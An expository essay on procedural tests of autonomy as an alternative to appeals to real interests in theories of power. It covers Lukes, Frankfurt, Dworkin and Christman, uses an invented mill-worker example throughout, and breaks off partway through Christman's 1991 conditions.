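# Procedural tests of autonomy as an alternative to real interests

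## Real interests and the appeal of judging how a preference was formed

Procedural tests of autonomy are ways of judging whether a preference is a person's own by how she came to have it, or by whether she accepts it on reflection, regardless of whether it is a good thing to want. The best-known versions come from the philosophers Harry Frankfurt, Gerald Dworkin and John Christman. Political theorists care about these tests because, according to many theories of power, people can be dominated without noticing it, since power has shaped what they want. To say this of a contented person, a theorist seems to need a view of her "real interests", meaning what is good for her or what she would want if power had not shaped her wants. Appealing to real interests invites the charge of paternalism, which is overriding people's judgement for their own good and without their consent. Procedural tests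 seem to avoid this charge while still allowing theorists to say that a contented person is dominated.

### Power over what people want

The modern dispute goes back to a short text that the sociologist Steven Lukes published in 1974. He reprinted it almost unaltered in *Power* (Lukes, 2005) and added two long chapters of corrections and replies.

In 1974 Lukes criticized two accounts of power. The political scientist Robert Dahl had studied decisions in New Haven and counted whose proposals won and lost when people openly disagreed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz answered that people also exercise power by keeping issues off the agenda, so that a grievance never gets a hearing. Lukes objected that with either account, an observer can identify power only by finding a conflict, or at least a grievance. He added what he called a third dimension. A can get B to do what B does not want to do,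 but A can also shape what B wants, so that no grievance arises. He thought the means were mostly mundane, such as control of information, the mass media and upbringing.

This requires real interests because any claim that A has exercised power over B contains a counterfactual about what B would otherwise have thought or done. In open conflict, the counterfactual is evident because B is visibly trying to do something else. In the third dimension, B is not trying to do anything else, so the observer has to find other grounds for the counterfactual.

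Even a well-supported counterfactual is not enough to establish domination. Parents, teachers and neighbours shape everybody's wants, and Lukes grants that we get most of our beliefs about what is true and right this way. People also scale down their wants to fit what they can get, without anyone intending it (theorists call these adaptive preferences). Lukes counts the shaping of wants as domination only when it works against the interests of the person whose wants are shaped. Since her stated wants match those of the powerful, her interests must be something other than her stated wants.

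Lukes defines a preference as a standing disposition to choose some states of affairs over others, as opposed to a passing whim. He distinguishes three uses of "interest". Some writers equate a person's interests with her preferences, including those she has had no chance to voice. Others mean the things anyone needs to live a satisfactory life by their own standards, such as health, shelter and bodily safety, so damage to her health is against her interests even if she seeks it out. Still others mean whatever makes up a worthwhile life for her, which she may fail to prefer. Only the second and third uses allow a contented person to have interests that her preferences do not reflect.

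Claims about real interests also leave room for abuse. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, complained in 1963 that an analyst who may assign "real" interests to a class can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with him. Nothing they said or did would then count against the analyst's theory.

### A worker who does not want a union

In an invented case, a woman works at the only mill in a company town. The company owns most of the houses, pays for the school and prints the local newspaper. For years the paper has reported the strikes in the region that ended in closures and hardly any that ended in a raise. An organiser offers her a union card and she turns it down. Nobody has threatened her. She thinks that unions shut mills and that the company has been good to her family, and she likes her life.

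A substantive test judges a preference at least partly by what it is a preference for. An observer applying one here would ask what unions do for mill workers. If union members at comparable mills earn more and lose fewer fingers, the observer concludes that her preference runs against her real interests and, if the company's influence explains the preference, that the company dominates her. If the company would close the mill rather than bargain, the observer might instead decide that she is right. Her contentment does not determine the observer's judgment in either case.

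A procedural test judges a preference by how the person came to have it or whether she endorses it, that is, accepts it on reflection as her own. The observer now has to ask different questions. Where did she get the idea that unions shut mills, and did the company keep other reports from her? Would she still hold it if she knew how the newspaper picked its stories? Does she accept the preference on reflection, and has the company also influenced how she reflects? If the test is content-neutral, meaning that it rules out no preference because of its content, the observer must put the same questions to the worker at the next loom who signs the card because the organiser lied to her about wages. That second worker's preference may pass a substantive test, since joining is good for her. If the first worker's answers are satisfactory, the observer has to let her refusal stand, even while thinking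 it a mistake.

Judging how a preference was formed is appealing because the observer need not know whether, for example, unions are good for people. Critics doubt that anyone can write the questions for such a test without assuming some view about what is worth wanting.

### The procedural element in Lukes's first answer

Lukes was aware of the danger that Polsby pointed to, and his answer in 1974 already went some way towards a procedural test. He asked whether A can exercise power over B in B's own real interests. One answer is that A can, but only until B recognises those interests, at which point the power relation ends. Another is that B has a real interest in autonomy itself, so almost any control over a resisting B is against B's real interests. Lukes thought that the first answer could license tyranny and that the second would count almost all influence as power. He was drawn to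 the second but chose the first, with a safeguard. Identifying B's real interests is "not up to A, but to B", who must be choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and in particular independently of A's power, for instance through democratic participation.

The safeguard specifies the conditions under which people choose and leaves the choice to them. If the mill worker were free of the company's power and still refused the card, Lukes would no longer have grounds to say that the company had turned her against her real interests.

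Still, the test is only partly procedural. It concerns what she would choose, and is not a direct test of how she formed the preference she has. Lukes's main example, from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in American cities, also includes a judgement about the content of preferences. Gary and East Chicago, in Indiana, were neighbouring steel towns with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted against the pollution in 1949, but Gary, which US Steel had built, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power kept the issue from coming up, though the company did almost nothing. Lukes admitted that several things made the counterfactual easy to support in Gary. Hardly anyone disputes that people have an interest in not being poisoned. Residents with better information would very plausibly have preferred clean air if it did not cost them their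 jobs, and comparable people elsewhere, who were less subject to this power, did choose it.

Crenson described the first of these as the observer's opinion about the value of human life. Only the comparison with other towns meets the requirement of relative autonomy, and it is not very strong. Crenson backed up the two case studies with interviews of political leaders in 51 cities, but most of his correlations were between 0.20 and 0.40, and Lukes conceded that they support the hypotheses only weakly.

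For harder cases, Lukes proposed watching what people do when the apparatus of power loosens. He pointed to the Czechs in 1968 and to India's Untouchables. Many Untouchables converted at various times to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which preached equality, although outsiders might have taken the caste system for a genuine consensus. For the mill worker, the equivalent would be to count who takes the card after the newspaper and the houses are sold. Lukes held that such evidence could support a claim about imposed consent but would never be conclusive. He also admitted in a note that his account still lacked a sustained discussion of what autonomy is and what conditions it requires. This is a large gap, because the safeguard depends on that discussion.

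### The objections of Benton and Bradshaw

The social theorist Ted Benton criticized the safeguard in 1981, in a passage that Lukes later quoted at length. The mill worker can serve as B in Benton's argument.

Benton begins by asking who does the judging. The actual worker turns the card down, but her interests are supposed to be revealed by what she would choose under conditions that do not hold and perhaps never will. Nobody can ask her under those conditions, so an observer has to say what she would choose. Lukes had promised that B would identify B's interests, but on Benton's reading another person still ascribes them, however good that person's intentions.

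Benton then asks how much power the company must lose before her next answer counts as her own. Is selling the newspaper enough, or must it give up the houses and the school too? A third party may also have gained power in the meantime. If the union comes to run the town, her new enthusiasm for it may owe as much to the union's influence as her old loyalty owed to the company's.

One could imagine her choosing in any number of circumstances, such as after reading a history of the labour movement or after a religious conversion. Because the observer already has a conception of what interests are, he or she singles out relative autonomy as the circumstance that shows where her interests lie.

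Finally, Benton doubts that the counterfactual is always coherent. If removing the company's power means imagining a different school and childhood and a differently organised town, it is hard to see why the person making the choice would still be this worker.

Alan Bradshaw, the first critic to respond to Lukes in print, had made a related point in 1976. He wrote that trying to imagine B free of power leads towards "a ridiculously barren, asocial arena". People get their wants from living among others who influence them, and a worker whom nobody had influenced would have no opinion about unions. Bradshaw also accused Lukes of putting a Marxian notion to un-Marxist use. Marxists can identify workers' interests from a theory of class, but Lukes had kept the notion of real interests and dropped the theory.

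These objections are not equally strong. The first is true but less damaging than it appears, because observers can have good evidence about what people would choose, as the comparison of Gary with East Chicago shows. How much power must be removed is a hard question of degree, and Lukes only ever spoke of *relative* autonomy. The worry that she would be a different person is serious for wants that go back to early childhood, but much less so for an opinion she picked up from last year's newspapers. But no evidence can settle which conditions reveal real interests. This objection also applies to procedural tests, since anyone who proposes one has to say which ways of forming a preference are acceptable.

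Benton called this a "paradox of emancipation". A theorist who respects subordinate people's wishes as they are has no reason to want them freed, but a theorist who sets those wishes aside is proposing to free them by some means other than their own decision.

### Lukes's reply of 2005

By 2005 Lukes had given up part of his original framework. He now thought it was a mistake to define power as affecting people against their interests, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use, and powerful people can also advance the interests of others. But he still tied domination to interests, and he still defended the external standpoint. Saying that power has shaped someone's beliefs and desires so that she complies already involves making judgements that differ from hers, so an observer who refuses to make such judgements has given up the third dimension of power.

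Lukes did concede that there is no canonical set of real interests. What counts as a real interest depends on the explainer's purpose, framework and methods, which the explainer has to justify. In a materialist explanation of why workers put up with capitalism, real interests are material ones. In a rational-choice explanation, they are a person's best interests once one stops taking the available options as fixed. So the steelworkers of Gary, forced to trade clean air against employment, have a real interest in making the two compatible, which would take pollution controls across the whole United States. A third framework starts from basic human capabilities, and for this Lukes drew on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. She had described women's groups in Andhra Pradesh, India, whose members quickly stopped seeing merit in traditions of deference they had once thought good. Lukes took this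 as compelling evidence, provided one can show that no third source was pressuring the women. Benton had raised the same question about outside pressure.

He treated "false consciousness" similarly, proposing to understand it as the power to mislead, for example through censorship and disinformation or by making arrangements seem natural when they could be different. Understood this way, the term need not imply that the theorist has private access to the truth.

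The reply answers the objection about the choice of conditions by accepting that the observer chooses them and should defend the choice. This creates a problem in the case of the mill. A materialist will say that the worker's real interest lies in higher wages. Someone who starts from capabilities may care more about whether she has any say over her work. A theorist who takes her interests to be the worthwhile life as she sees it might find loyalty to the company near the centre of that life. All three accounts can be sound as explanations. But "the company dominates her" is also an accusation, and it is odd for a company to be guilty under one explanatory framework and innocent under another. The worker also has less say in identifying her interests. In 1974 this was supposed to be up to her, whereas now her choices under better conditions are one kind of evidence for a claim that somebody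 else frames.

The book's later editions leave this position in place. According to the literary agent Georgina Capel's page on *Power*, the third edition (2021) keeps the 1974 text and the 2005 additions and adds two chapters, which the bookseller Akademika lists as "Domination and Consent" and "Exploring the Third Dimension". Lukes also seems to stand by the old vocabulary. In *When and how is power visible in politics?*, an interview from the Institute for Human Sciences (IWM) in Vienna, the interviewer introduces real interests and false consciousness as notions that Lukes has continued to defend.

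### Unwanted influence on how people form interests

Long before Lukes's reply, a 1987 article in the philosophy journal *Inquiry* suggested testing the process that produces a preference rather than the preference itself. The article accepted that power can mould beliefs and desires, but argued that Lukes, against his own libertarian intentions, still left the social critic as the best judge of what an oppressed group really wants. It proposed treating power as an unwanted intrusion on people's "formative practices", the activities in which they form and discover their interests. On this view, only the people concerned can say what their interests are.

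For the mill, this means looking at what the company does to the places where workers make up their minds. Perhaps it forbids meetings in the canteen, or gets rid of the teacher who ran an evening class on labour law. An observer can object to these things without knowing what the workers would have concluded. This removes most of Benton's difficulties, since nobody has to speak for an imaginary worker. It also removes Bradshaw's, because the author assumed that people only ever form interests in company with others. The account needs a conception of interest formation as entirely social yet potentially free. The author found none in Michel Foucault or Jürgen Habermas, the obvious places to look, and recommended studying people's actual practices, which involve the whole person and not only the intellect, rather than an idealised discussion.

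The weak point is the word "unwanted". A ban on a meeting that workers want to hold is clearly unwanted, but then there is a grievance, which Bachrach and Baratz could have found. Where the third dimension works best, people welcome the influence. The mill worker likes her newspaper and is grateful for the school, so on a literal reading of the proposal the company has done nothing to her. The obvious repair is to ask whether she would still welcome the influence if she understood what it was doing. This brings back a counterfactual, along with some of Benton's questions, but it is a smaller one than Lukes needed, because she keeps her childhood, her town and her job and only learns how she came by her opinion of unions.

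## The hierarchical test of Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin

The earliest modern procedural test considers only what a person now thinks of a preference, not how it arose. Harry Frankfurt proposed it in 1971 in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, later reprinted in Gary Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt wanted to know what distinguishes persons from other animals and what it means for someone's will to be free. He was not writing about politics, or even about autonomy. Gerald Dworkin was developing a very similar idea under the name of autonomy, and Christman's survey of the field, *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), treats the two accounts as one model. Philosophers call the model hierarchical because it separates people's desires from the desires they have about those desires.

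### Frankfurt's test

First-order desires are desires to do or not do something. Frankfurt uses "want" loosely, so a person can want something without feeling anything about it, without knowing that she wants it, or while wanting something else more.

Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for whichever of these desires moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. Her will can differ from what she intends. She may firmly intend to stay at her desk and still go out, because her desire to go out was stronger.

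People also have desires about their desires, and Frankfurt thought that no other animal does. His example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them better if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he does not want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure that he could not get any if the craving came. His second-order desire therefore does not show which desire he would like to act on. The test needs a narrower kind of desire, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. This is a desire that a particular first-order desire move one to act. A man has a second-order volition if he wants his wish to concentrate on his work to be what drives him. He must already have that wish, whereas the doctor need not have any desire for the drug.

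The last step is to compare the person's will with her second-order volition. If they match, she has the will she wants.

Frankfurt tried this out on three drug addicts. All of them have the same physical addiction, and the craving always wins.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition in favour of refraining. Frankfurt argues that by taking sides in this way, the addict makes the desire to refrain more truly his own and withdraws from the desire for the drug. So the addict can sensibly say that an alien force drives him to take the drug, although the craving is literally his.

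The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. He has no view about what his will should be, so there is nothing for his will to match. He may be clever about getting the drug, and he may also want to refrain from taking it, but he does not care which desire moves him to act. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and he thinks adults sometimes act this way too.

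The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt says that this man's will is not free, because the craving would win whether or not he wanted it to. Yet he takes the drug of his own free will, since the desire that moves him is the one he wants to move him. He may also be morally responsible for taking it. This last verdict is the important one for questions about power. Later writers took from Frankfurt the idea that a desire becomes a person's own when she endorses it from a higher level, even if she could not have got rid of it.

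Frankfurt put almost no limits on how people arrive at their second-order volitions. They may form them on a whim, without moral considerations, and without any struggle. He also saw nothing incoherent in another agent being responsible for whether a person has a free will. In a footnote he imagined that somebody had deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He thought both of them may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, much as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for a light going on. In the footnote, the other person produced only the craving, and Frankfurt did not say what would follow if that person had also produced the addict's delight in it. That case matters most for theories of domination.

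### What the test finds in the mill

The mill worker who turns down the union card easily passes the hierarchical test. She acts on a first-order desire to refuse, and she would say, if asked, that she wants to be the sort of person who acts on loyalty to the company. Her workmate who signs because the organiser lied to her about wages also passes, if she is glad to be the sort of person who joins.

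The test does pick out a different woman, who wants to sign, is afraid of losing her company house, and despises herself for giving in to that fear. Like the unwilling addict, she lacks the will she wants, and an observer can say so without having any opinion about unions. This is a real strength of the test. But she has a grievance, so a researcher looking for suppressed grievances, as Bachrach and Baratz did, would find her without any theory of the will. Frankfurt's test detects conflict inside a person, whereas the shaping of wants that worried Lukes works by preventing conflict, so the test cannot detect it when it succeeds completely.

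Watson made the point in his introduction to the anthology by asking whether the citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions. The state in Aldous Huxley's novel conditions people to like the place it assigns them, so they have the desires they want to have and act on them. Frankfurt's distinctions do illuminate compulsive desires, but Watson concluded that brainwashing and indoctrination need a different treatment.

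Frankfurt never claimed to offer a test for domination, and his answer about the willing addict is quite plausible as an answer about blame. Problems arise when a theorist uses his test to decide whether a contented person's preferences are really hers.

### The regress

Suppose the mill worker's refusal is her own because she endorses it. The endorsement is also a desire, so one can ask what makes that desire her own. If the answer is a third-level endorsement, the same question arises about that endorsement, and so on.

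Only a few outcomes seem possible. The series could go on forever, which is more than anyone's mind can manage. It could end in an unendorsed desire, but then her ownership of all the desires below depends on one that has not passed the test, a difficulty Christman calls the "ab initio problem". Or something other than endorsement from above could make the top desire hers, in which case the hierarchy is not the full explanation.

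Frankfurt's wanton does not care which of his first-order desires wins. Watson (1975) objected in *Free Agency* that a person could likewise be a wanton about her second-order volitions, not caring which of those wins. He argued that second-order volitions are just more desires, and a desire has no authority over another merely because it is about it, so bringing them into a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders".

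Christman reports an example of this from Marilyn Friedman. A woman has learned the principle that a good wife does the housework, and she makes herself do the dishes although she hates doing it. In Frankfurt's terms, the principle represents her own will and the hatred is alien to it. But if her upbringing drilled the principle into her, the hatred may be better evidence of what she thinks. An observer who always favors the higher-order desire will sometimes favor the views of the people who instilled it over the person's own.

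Watson proposed distinguishing what a person values from what she merely desires. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing it. Watson took a person's values to be the ends and principles that she would state, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good and defensible life. She is free when they govern what she does. He also thought that Frankfurt had misdescribed how people make up their minds, because they mostly ask which course of action is worth taking, and seldom which of their existing desires they want to act on. This seems right about the mill worker. She asks herself whether to join, and her approval of her own motives, if she has ever thought about them, follows from her answer.

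Watson's distinction does not depend on what a desire is for, so his account is as content-neutral as Frankfurt's. He noticed that some attitudes, such as a horror of divorce, come purely from upbringing and persist after a person has stopped seeing any justification for them. His account treats these as mere desires. But if her upbringing has also formed her judgement, so that she sincerely thinks divorce wicked, the horror agrees with her values and Watson has no grounds to object. In a 1982 footnote he admitted that the point about brainwashing applied equally to his own essay. His objection removes the authority of higher-order desires but supplies no test for influence that has shaped a person's values as well as her desires.

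### Decisive commitment and satisfaction

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in his 1971 essay. He wrote that common sense and fatigue usually stop people from forming desires at ever higher levels, and that a person can also stop without being arbitrary. When someone identifies "decisively" with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. If a man wants without reservation to be driven by his work, and someone asks whether he wants to want this, he can answer that no such question arises.

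Watson thought this reply either failed or conceded his point. If "decisive" only means that the person declines to go any higher, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment is what makes a desire the person's own, the desire's level is irrelevant, and people might as well commit themselves directly to a course of action. This objection is hard to answer. Frankfurt had introduced the levels to explain why one desire counts as the person's own, and although decisiveness ends the series of questions, it also replaces the levels as the explanation.

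Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he wrote that a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. He compared this with checking a sum. Someone who has added up the figures several times and is confident of the total has a good reason to stop, although she could always check again. She could be wrong, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes in setting out his reply, that is true of all deliberation. Frankfurt added that by deciding in this way a person overcomes a division in herself and constrains her later choices.

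This is a good account of when it is reasonable to stop deliberating, and I think it answers the charge of arbitrariness. It does not help with implanted endorsements, because the belief that further inquiry would change nothing can come from the same source as the endorsement. Christman imagines a hypnotist who implants a desire and instructs the victim to keep identifying with it even after learning about the hypnosis, so the victim's commitment is as decisive as anyone's.

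The mill worker is sure that no accurate inquiry would change her mind about unions. Suppose that a complete record of the region's strikes would change it. Her belief is then false, but it still satisfies Frankfurt's definition. One could tighten the definition by requiring good objective grounds for the commitment, whatever the person knows or wants. Christman considers this reading in a later article, *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), and rejects it because it would separate autonomy from the judgements that real people make. A milder change would require her belief to be true, so that she really would keep to her decision if she inquired further. Her own judgement would still decide the matter, but the observer would have to know what she would think under conditions she is not in, a kind of counterfactual that Frankfurt's test had avoided.

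Frankfurt later answered, in his lecture *The Faintest Passion* (1992), that a person identifies with a desire when she endorses it from a higher level and is satisfied with that endorsement. She is satisfied when she has no inclination to change her condition, provided this comes from some understanding of how things are with her and not from inattention. This satisfaction is not a further desire, belief or decision.

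Of Frankfurt's answers, satisfaction deals best with the regress, because an absence of restlessness is not a further attitude that would itself need endorsement. But Michael Bratman objected that exhaustion or depression can also leave someone with no inclination to change. For a theorist of domination, satisfaction is also close to the worst possible sign that a person's wants are her own. The loyal mill worker is fully satisfied. If the company, the school and the newspaper have shaped her wants, they have also produced her lack of restlessness, so an observer can't treat it as proof that the wants are hers.

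### Gerald Dworkin's formula

Gerald Dworkin's early view was close to Frankfurt's. In *Acting Freely* (1970) he suggested that a person acts freely when she acts for reasons that she does not mind acting from. A man who hands his wallet to a robber wants to save his life, but he minds having to act on that motive. The frightened mill worker who stays out of the union to keep her company house is in a similar position.

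Over the 1970s Dworkin turned this into a two-part account of autonomy, and he set out both parts together in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981). First, the person identifies with the influences that motivate her and assimilates them to herself. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, a thesis about Dworkin's theory, calls this authenticity. Second, the process of identifying must meet certain procedural constraints. This is procedural independence, which requires that nothing has influenced the identification in a way that makes it "in some way alien to the individual". Dworkin wrote that spelling this out requires separating the influences that subvert people's reflective and critical faculties from those that promote and improve them. He named hypnotic suggestion, manipulation, coercive persuasion and subliminal influence among the subverting ones. Andrews Reath, in the Routledge Encyclopedia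 of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998), describes a somewhat wider set, which also includes internal obstacles such as psychological disturbance, as well as "unacceptable social conditioning".

The condition is easiest to understand through a case where Frankfurt's test goes wrong. Suppose the mill worker originally wanted to join the union, and the company sent her to a hypnotist under the pretence of a medical check. He planted an aversion to unions, a wish to be a loyal employee, a firm conviction that she has thought the matter through, and a feeling of contentment about it. She now refuses the card, wants to be moved by her loyalty, has no reservations and is satisfied. The refusal counts as her own under every version of Frankfurt's test. It fails Dworkin's, which also takes into account how she came to endorse it, because her endorsement is the hypnotist's work.

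The observer needs no opinion about unions to reach this verdict. If the union had hired the hypnotist to make a contented worker join, her signature would fail for the same reason, even if joining were good for her. This is what people hoped for from a procedural test. The formula is content-neutral and it detects an influence that the victim herself cannot see. It also improves on Lukes's safeguard in one respect. An observer using Dworkin's formula does not have to reconstruct what the worker would have chosen in a town without the company. It is enough to establish that the hypnosis happened and that it explains her endorsement. (A person may of course go through hypnosis and come to the same view for unrelated reasons, so the explanation matters as well as the event.)

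Irving Thalberg thought that the regress would return. As Christman summarizes the charge, an act of identification that must itself be autonomous needs a higher act of identification, which must meet the same condition, and so on. Thalberg is right if procedural independence requires a person to endorse the way she came to her endorsement. But Dworkin's wording allows a simpler reading, in which independence depends on what caused the endorsement. Whether hypnosis produced it, for example, does not depend on any further desire of hers. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008), an article on second-order desires, accordingly treats Frankfurt's and Dworkin's kinds of theory as different answers to the regress. Frankfurt looks for a structure of the will that needs no further support, while Dworkin puts conditions on the process that forms the endorsement.

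The causal reading stops the regress, but the theorist then has to say which causes are acceptable, and the person's own attitudes no longer settle that. Dworkin also replied more directly that people do not in fact keep reflecting at higher and higher levels, and he saw no reason why a theory should require them to. Christman (1991) thought this reply was not enough, because the fact that people stop somewhere does not explain why the attitudes at the level where they happen to stop should count as their own.

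### The revision of 1988

Dworkin changed his mind about the other half of the formula. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*, which opens with the chapter *The nature of autonomy* (1988), he no longer made autonomy depend on whether a person identifies with her desires. He defined it instead as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and desires, and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. An autonomous person can ask whether to go along with her motives, and either answer is compatible with her autonomy. Dworkin kept the requirement of procedural independence.

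This is largely because Dworkin, as Vice reports, was asking what makes a person autonomous, and he looked for the answer in an ability the person has and uses. He called autonomy a global concept, which applies to a person's life over long stretches. Identification is local and can come and go within a week. Someone who accepts his craving for cigarettes on Monday, rejects it on Tuesday and accepts it again by Friday has not lost and regained his autonomy. His changes of mind are some evidence that he is thinking about the craving.

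The old formula also made autonomy too easy to acquire. The unwilling addict fails it because his craving conflicts with his second-order volition. He can end the conflict by beating the craving, or by giving up and learning to like being an addict. Under the old formula, giving up makes him autonomous with regard to the drug, provided that nobody hypnotised him into it. Under the revised account, he gains no autonomy by giving up, because his capacity to assess the craving and act on that assessment has not increased.

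Christman also objected to identification, for reasons different from Dworkin's, as he notes in the 1991 article. To identify with a desire might mean acknowledging it as part of oneself, but people acknowledge many desires that they are stuck with, including some that others conditioned into them. It might instead mean approving of the desire. Then nobody could have an autonomous desire that she disapproves of, and a fully autonomous person would have to be perfect in her own eyes. A smoker who wishes he did not enjoy smoking, but who took it up knowing what he was doing, seems to be a counterexample. Treating autonomy as a capacity to reflect avoids the choice between these meanings.

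Under the revised account, an observer of the mill needs to know whether the worker can examine her loyalty and drop it if she sees reason to, rather than whether she approves of it. This makes the account better for studying power that works by preventing doubts. A company that closes the evening class on labour law has damaged the workers' ability to examine their opinions, whether or not any of them miss the class. The proposal in *Inquiry* to look at people's formative practices has the same advantage, but it has difficulty with influences that people welcome, and the revised account does not.

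But a charge of domination usually concerns a particular preference, such as this woman's refusal of this card. She may be a thoughtful person who has changed her mind about religion, her marriage and how to vote, but has only ever heard one side of the argument about unions. Judged over her whole life, she has the capacity that Dworkin describes, yet the company may still have produced her refusal. To assess the refusal itself, the observer has to fall back on procedural independence, so after 1988 a dispute about power depends mostly on that condition.

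### Where subversion begins

The company's newspaper is a harder case than hypnosis and much closer to what Lukes had in mind. Every one of its reports about failed strikes may have been true. The two sides in the town would disagree about whether the newspaper subverts its readers' critical faculties. Dworkin's list does not settle this, because although it includes "manipulation", they would also disagree about whether the newspaper manipulates. The word "unacceptable" before "social conditioning" creates the same problem in Reath's version. Dworkin knew that the distinction had to be more than ad hoc, and Reath writes that the burden on such a theory is to spell the conditions out.

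A principle would have to explain why the items are on the list. One might say that an influence subverts reflection when it bypasses a person's reasoning. This covers hypnosis and subliminal messages, but also most of what parents do with small children, who learn to share and tell the truth through praise, habit and imitation long before they can weigh reasons for doing so. It also seems to miss the newspaper, which gives its readers reasons, since they draw a sensible conclusion from the strikes they have heard about.

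Deception works a little better as a criterion, since a selection of true reports can mislead. But all teaching is selective. The town school has no time for most of history, and a union's evening class would probably dwell on the strikes that succeeded. To call one selection misleading and another fair, an observer needs some idea of what a fair picture of unions is. This is a question of fact, not of what is worth wanting, so the test would remain procedural. But the observer would have to know a good deal about the subject of the preference, and a procedural test had seemed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

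Looking at the influencer's motives doesn't help much either. The company wants cheap labour, but a farmer who brings up his daughter to love farming may also want someone to take over the farm. And people can scale down their wants to fit a poor town without anyone intending it.

Dworkin's contrast between influences that subvert the critical faculties and those that "promote and improve them" is more promising than his list. An observer could ignore the technique and examine its effect on the person's ability to think. The observer could find out whether, after ten years with the newspaper, she is worse at noticing a one-sided report, whether she knows where to find another account, and whether it occurs to her to look. A loyal worker could do well on this test and an eager union member badly. The test also explains why hypnosis with an instruction to ignore all later evidence belongs on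 the list and learning arithmetic from a strict teacher does not.

The test does not remove every dispute. Suppose an evening class trains workers to spot slanted reports about strikes, and most of those who attend go on to join the union. The teacher will say that the class improved their judgement, and the company may reply that it made them suspicious of one side only. To decide between them, one has to test the workers' judgement on other subjects, including the union's own leaflets, and not count their joining as a sign that they have learned to think. An observer who does count it has started to judge the preference by its content.

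Vice thinks that a test of autonomy must still consider the content of a person's values. She argues that some people satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and are clearly not autonomous. Her main example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who reflects on his life and identifies with his role. Vice denies that he is autonomous because some values hinder the reflection that autonomy needs. If Stevens's ideal of service has made him unable to question it, he has lost a capacity, and Dworkin can say so on his later account without objecting to a life of service. If Stevens can question the ideal and keeps it, Vice's objection is to what he chose to live for. One way to test this is to compare him with a doctor or a monk who has the same upbringing and the same habits of reflection. Readers who find the monk autonomous and the butler not are reacting to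 the value of the two lives. The same test applies to Dworkin's own example of a contented slave, whom he was prepared to call autonomous if the slave's reflection met the conditions.

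## The historical test of John Christman

Gerald Dworkin's condition of procedural independence made the history of a preference matter, but theorists still had to decide which influences subvert a person's reflection. John Christman tried to leave more of that decision to the person. His test is whether she resisted the process that formed her desire, or would have resisted it if she had noticed it.

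### Two people with the same values

The philosopher Alfred Mele has written several stories in which two people currently want the same things and have the same opinion of wanting them, although one of them got her values from manipulators. Cyr (2018) retells one of these stories in *Carving a Life from Legacy*.

Chuck enjoyed torturing animals as a boy, but he sometimes felt guilty or squeamish about it. He admired people who reject morality as a system for weaklings, so he deliberately rid himself of these feelings. Beth was self-centred and somewhat cruel at school. She disliked this in herself, worked on her character for years and became exceptionally kind. One night, while she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and replaces them with Chuck's, leaving her memories intact. She wakes up wanting to kill George, a neighbour she has always found unpleasant. The desire surprises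 her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly. She has no reservations about it, wants to act on it, and kills him.

Beth passes Frankfurt's test as easily as Chuck does, yet many readers think that Chuck's values are his own and that Beth's are not hers. Weimer (2009) argues in *Beyond History* that when two minds match like this, only their pasts can explain the difference.

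David Shoemaker suggested that a manipulated person lacks the ability to reflect critically on her implanted values and change them. Weimer replies that manipulators can leave this ability intact but make the new values so central to her identity that she judges everything else by them and rarely questions them. Requiring a person's desires to cohere over her whole life does not help either. Christman pointed out in *Autonomy and Personal History* that brainwashers could set someone on a course that she would follow consistently for the rest of her life.

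### Frankfurt's rejection of history

Frankfurt's 1971 essay did not say what follows if someone else has produced both a person's desire and her endorsement of it. Talbert (2009) reports in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that Frankfurt insisted in 2002 that a person is responsible for her actions even after the most invasive manipulation, as long as she has the right higher-order attitudes to the desires that move her. On this view, Beth's history does not matter because she now identifies with what she wants.

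Talbert defends the conclusion by arguing that to blame someone is to react to the ill will or indifference she has shown. If Beth maliciously injures a person, she shows ill will, whoever put it there. Cyr defends it by pointing out that we all begin life with a character we did not choose, the product of evolution, parents and society. If acting from such a character ruled out free will, nobody could ever become free.

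Cyr's argument is strong against any theory that requires people to have made themselves, but weaker against one that only excludes influences that bypass abilities a person already has. Small children have few such abilities to bypass, while Beth had spent years using hers. Talbert may be right about blame, and George's family may be entitled to resent Beth. But a theorist of domination is interested mainly in what the psychologists did to Beth, and it would be odd to conclude that she governs herself as well as she did the day before. Similarly, the mill worker's colleagues might fairly resent her refusal to join the union even if a company hypnotist caused it, but the company would still have dominated her.

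### The conditions of 1991

Christman's test applies to one desire at a time, so a woman may be autonomous in wanting to marry and not in wanting to smoke. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions before criticising them. In slightly plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

1. she paid attention to how the desire was developing and did not resist this, or would not have resisted it if she had paid attention;
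2. her lack of resistance was not (or would not have been) due to factors that inhibit self-reflection;
3. the reflection involved is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

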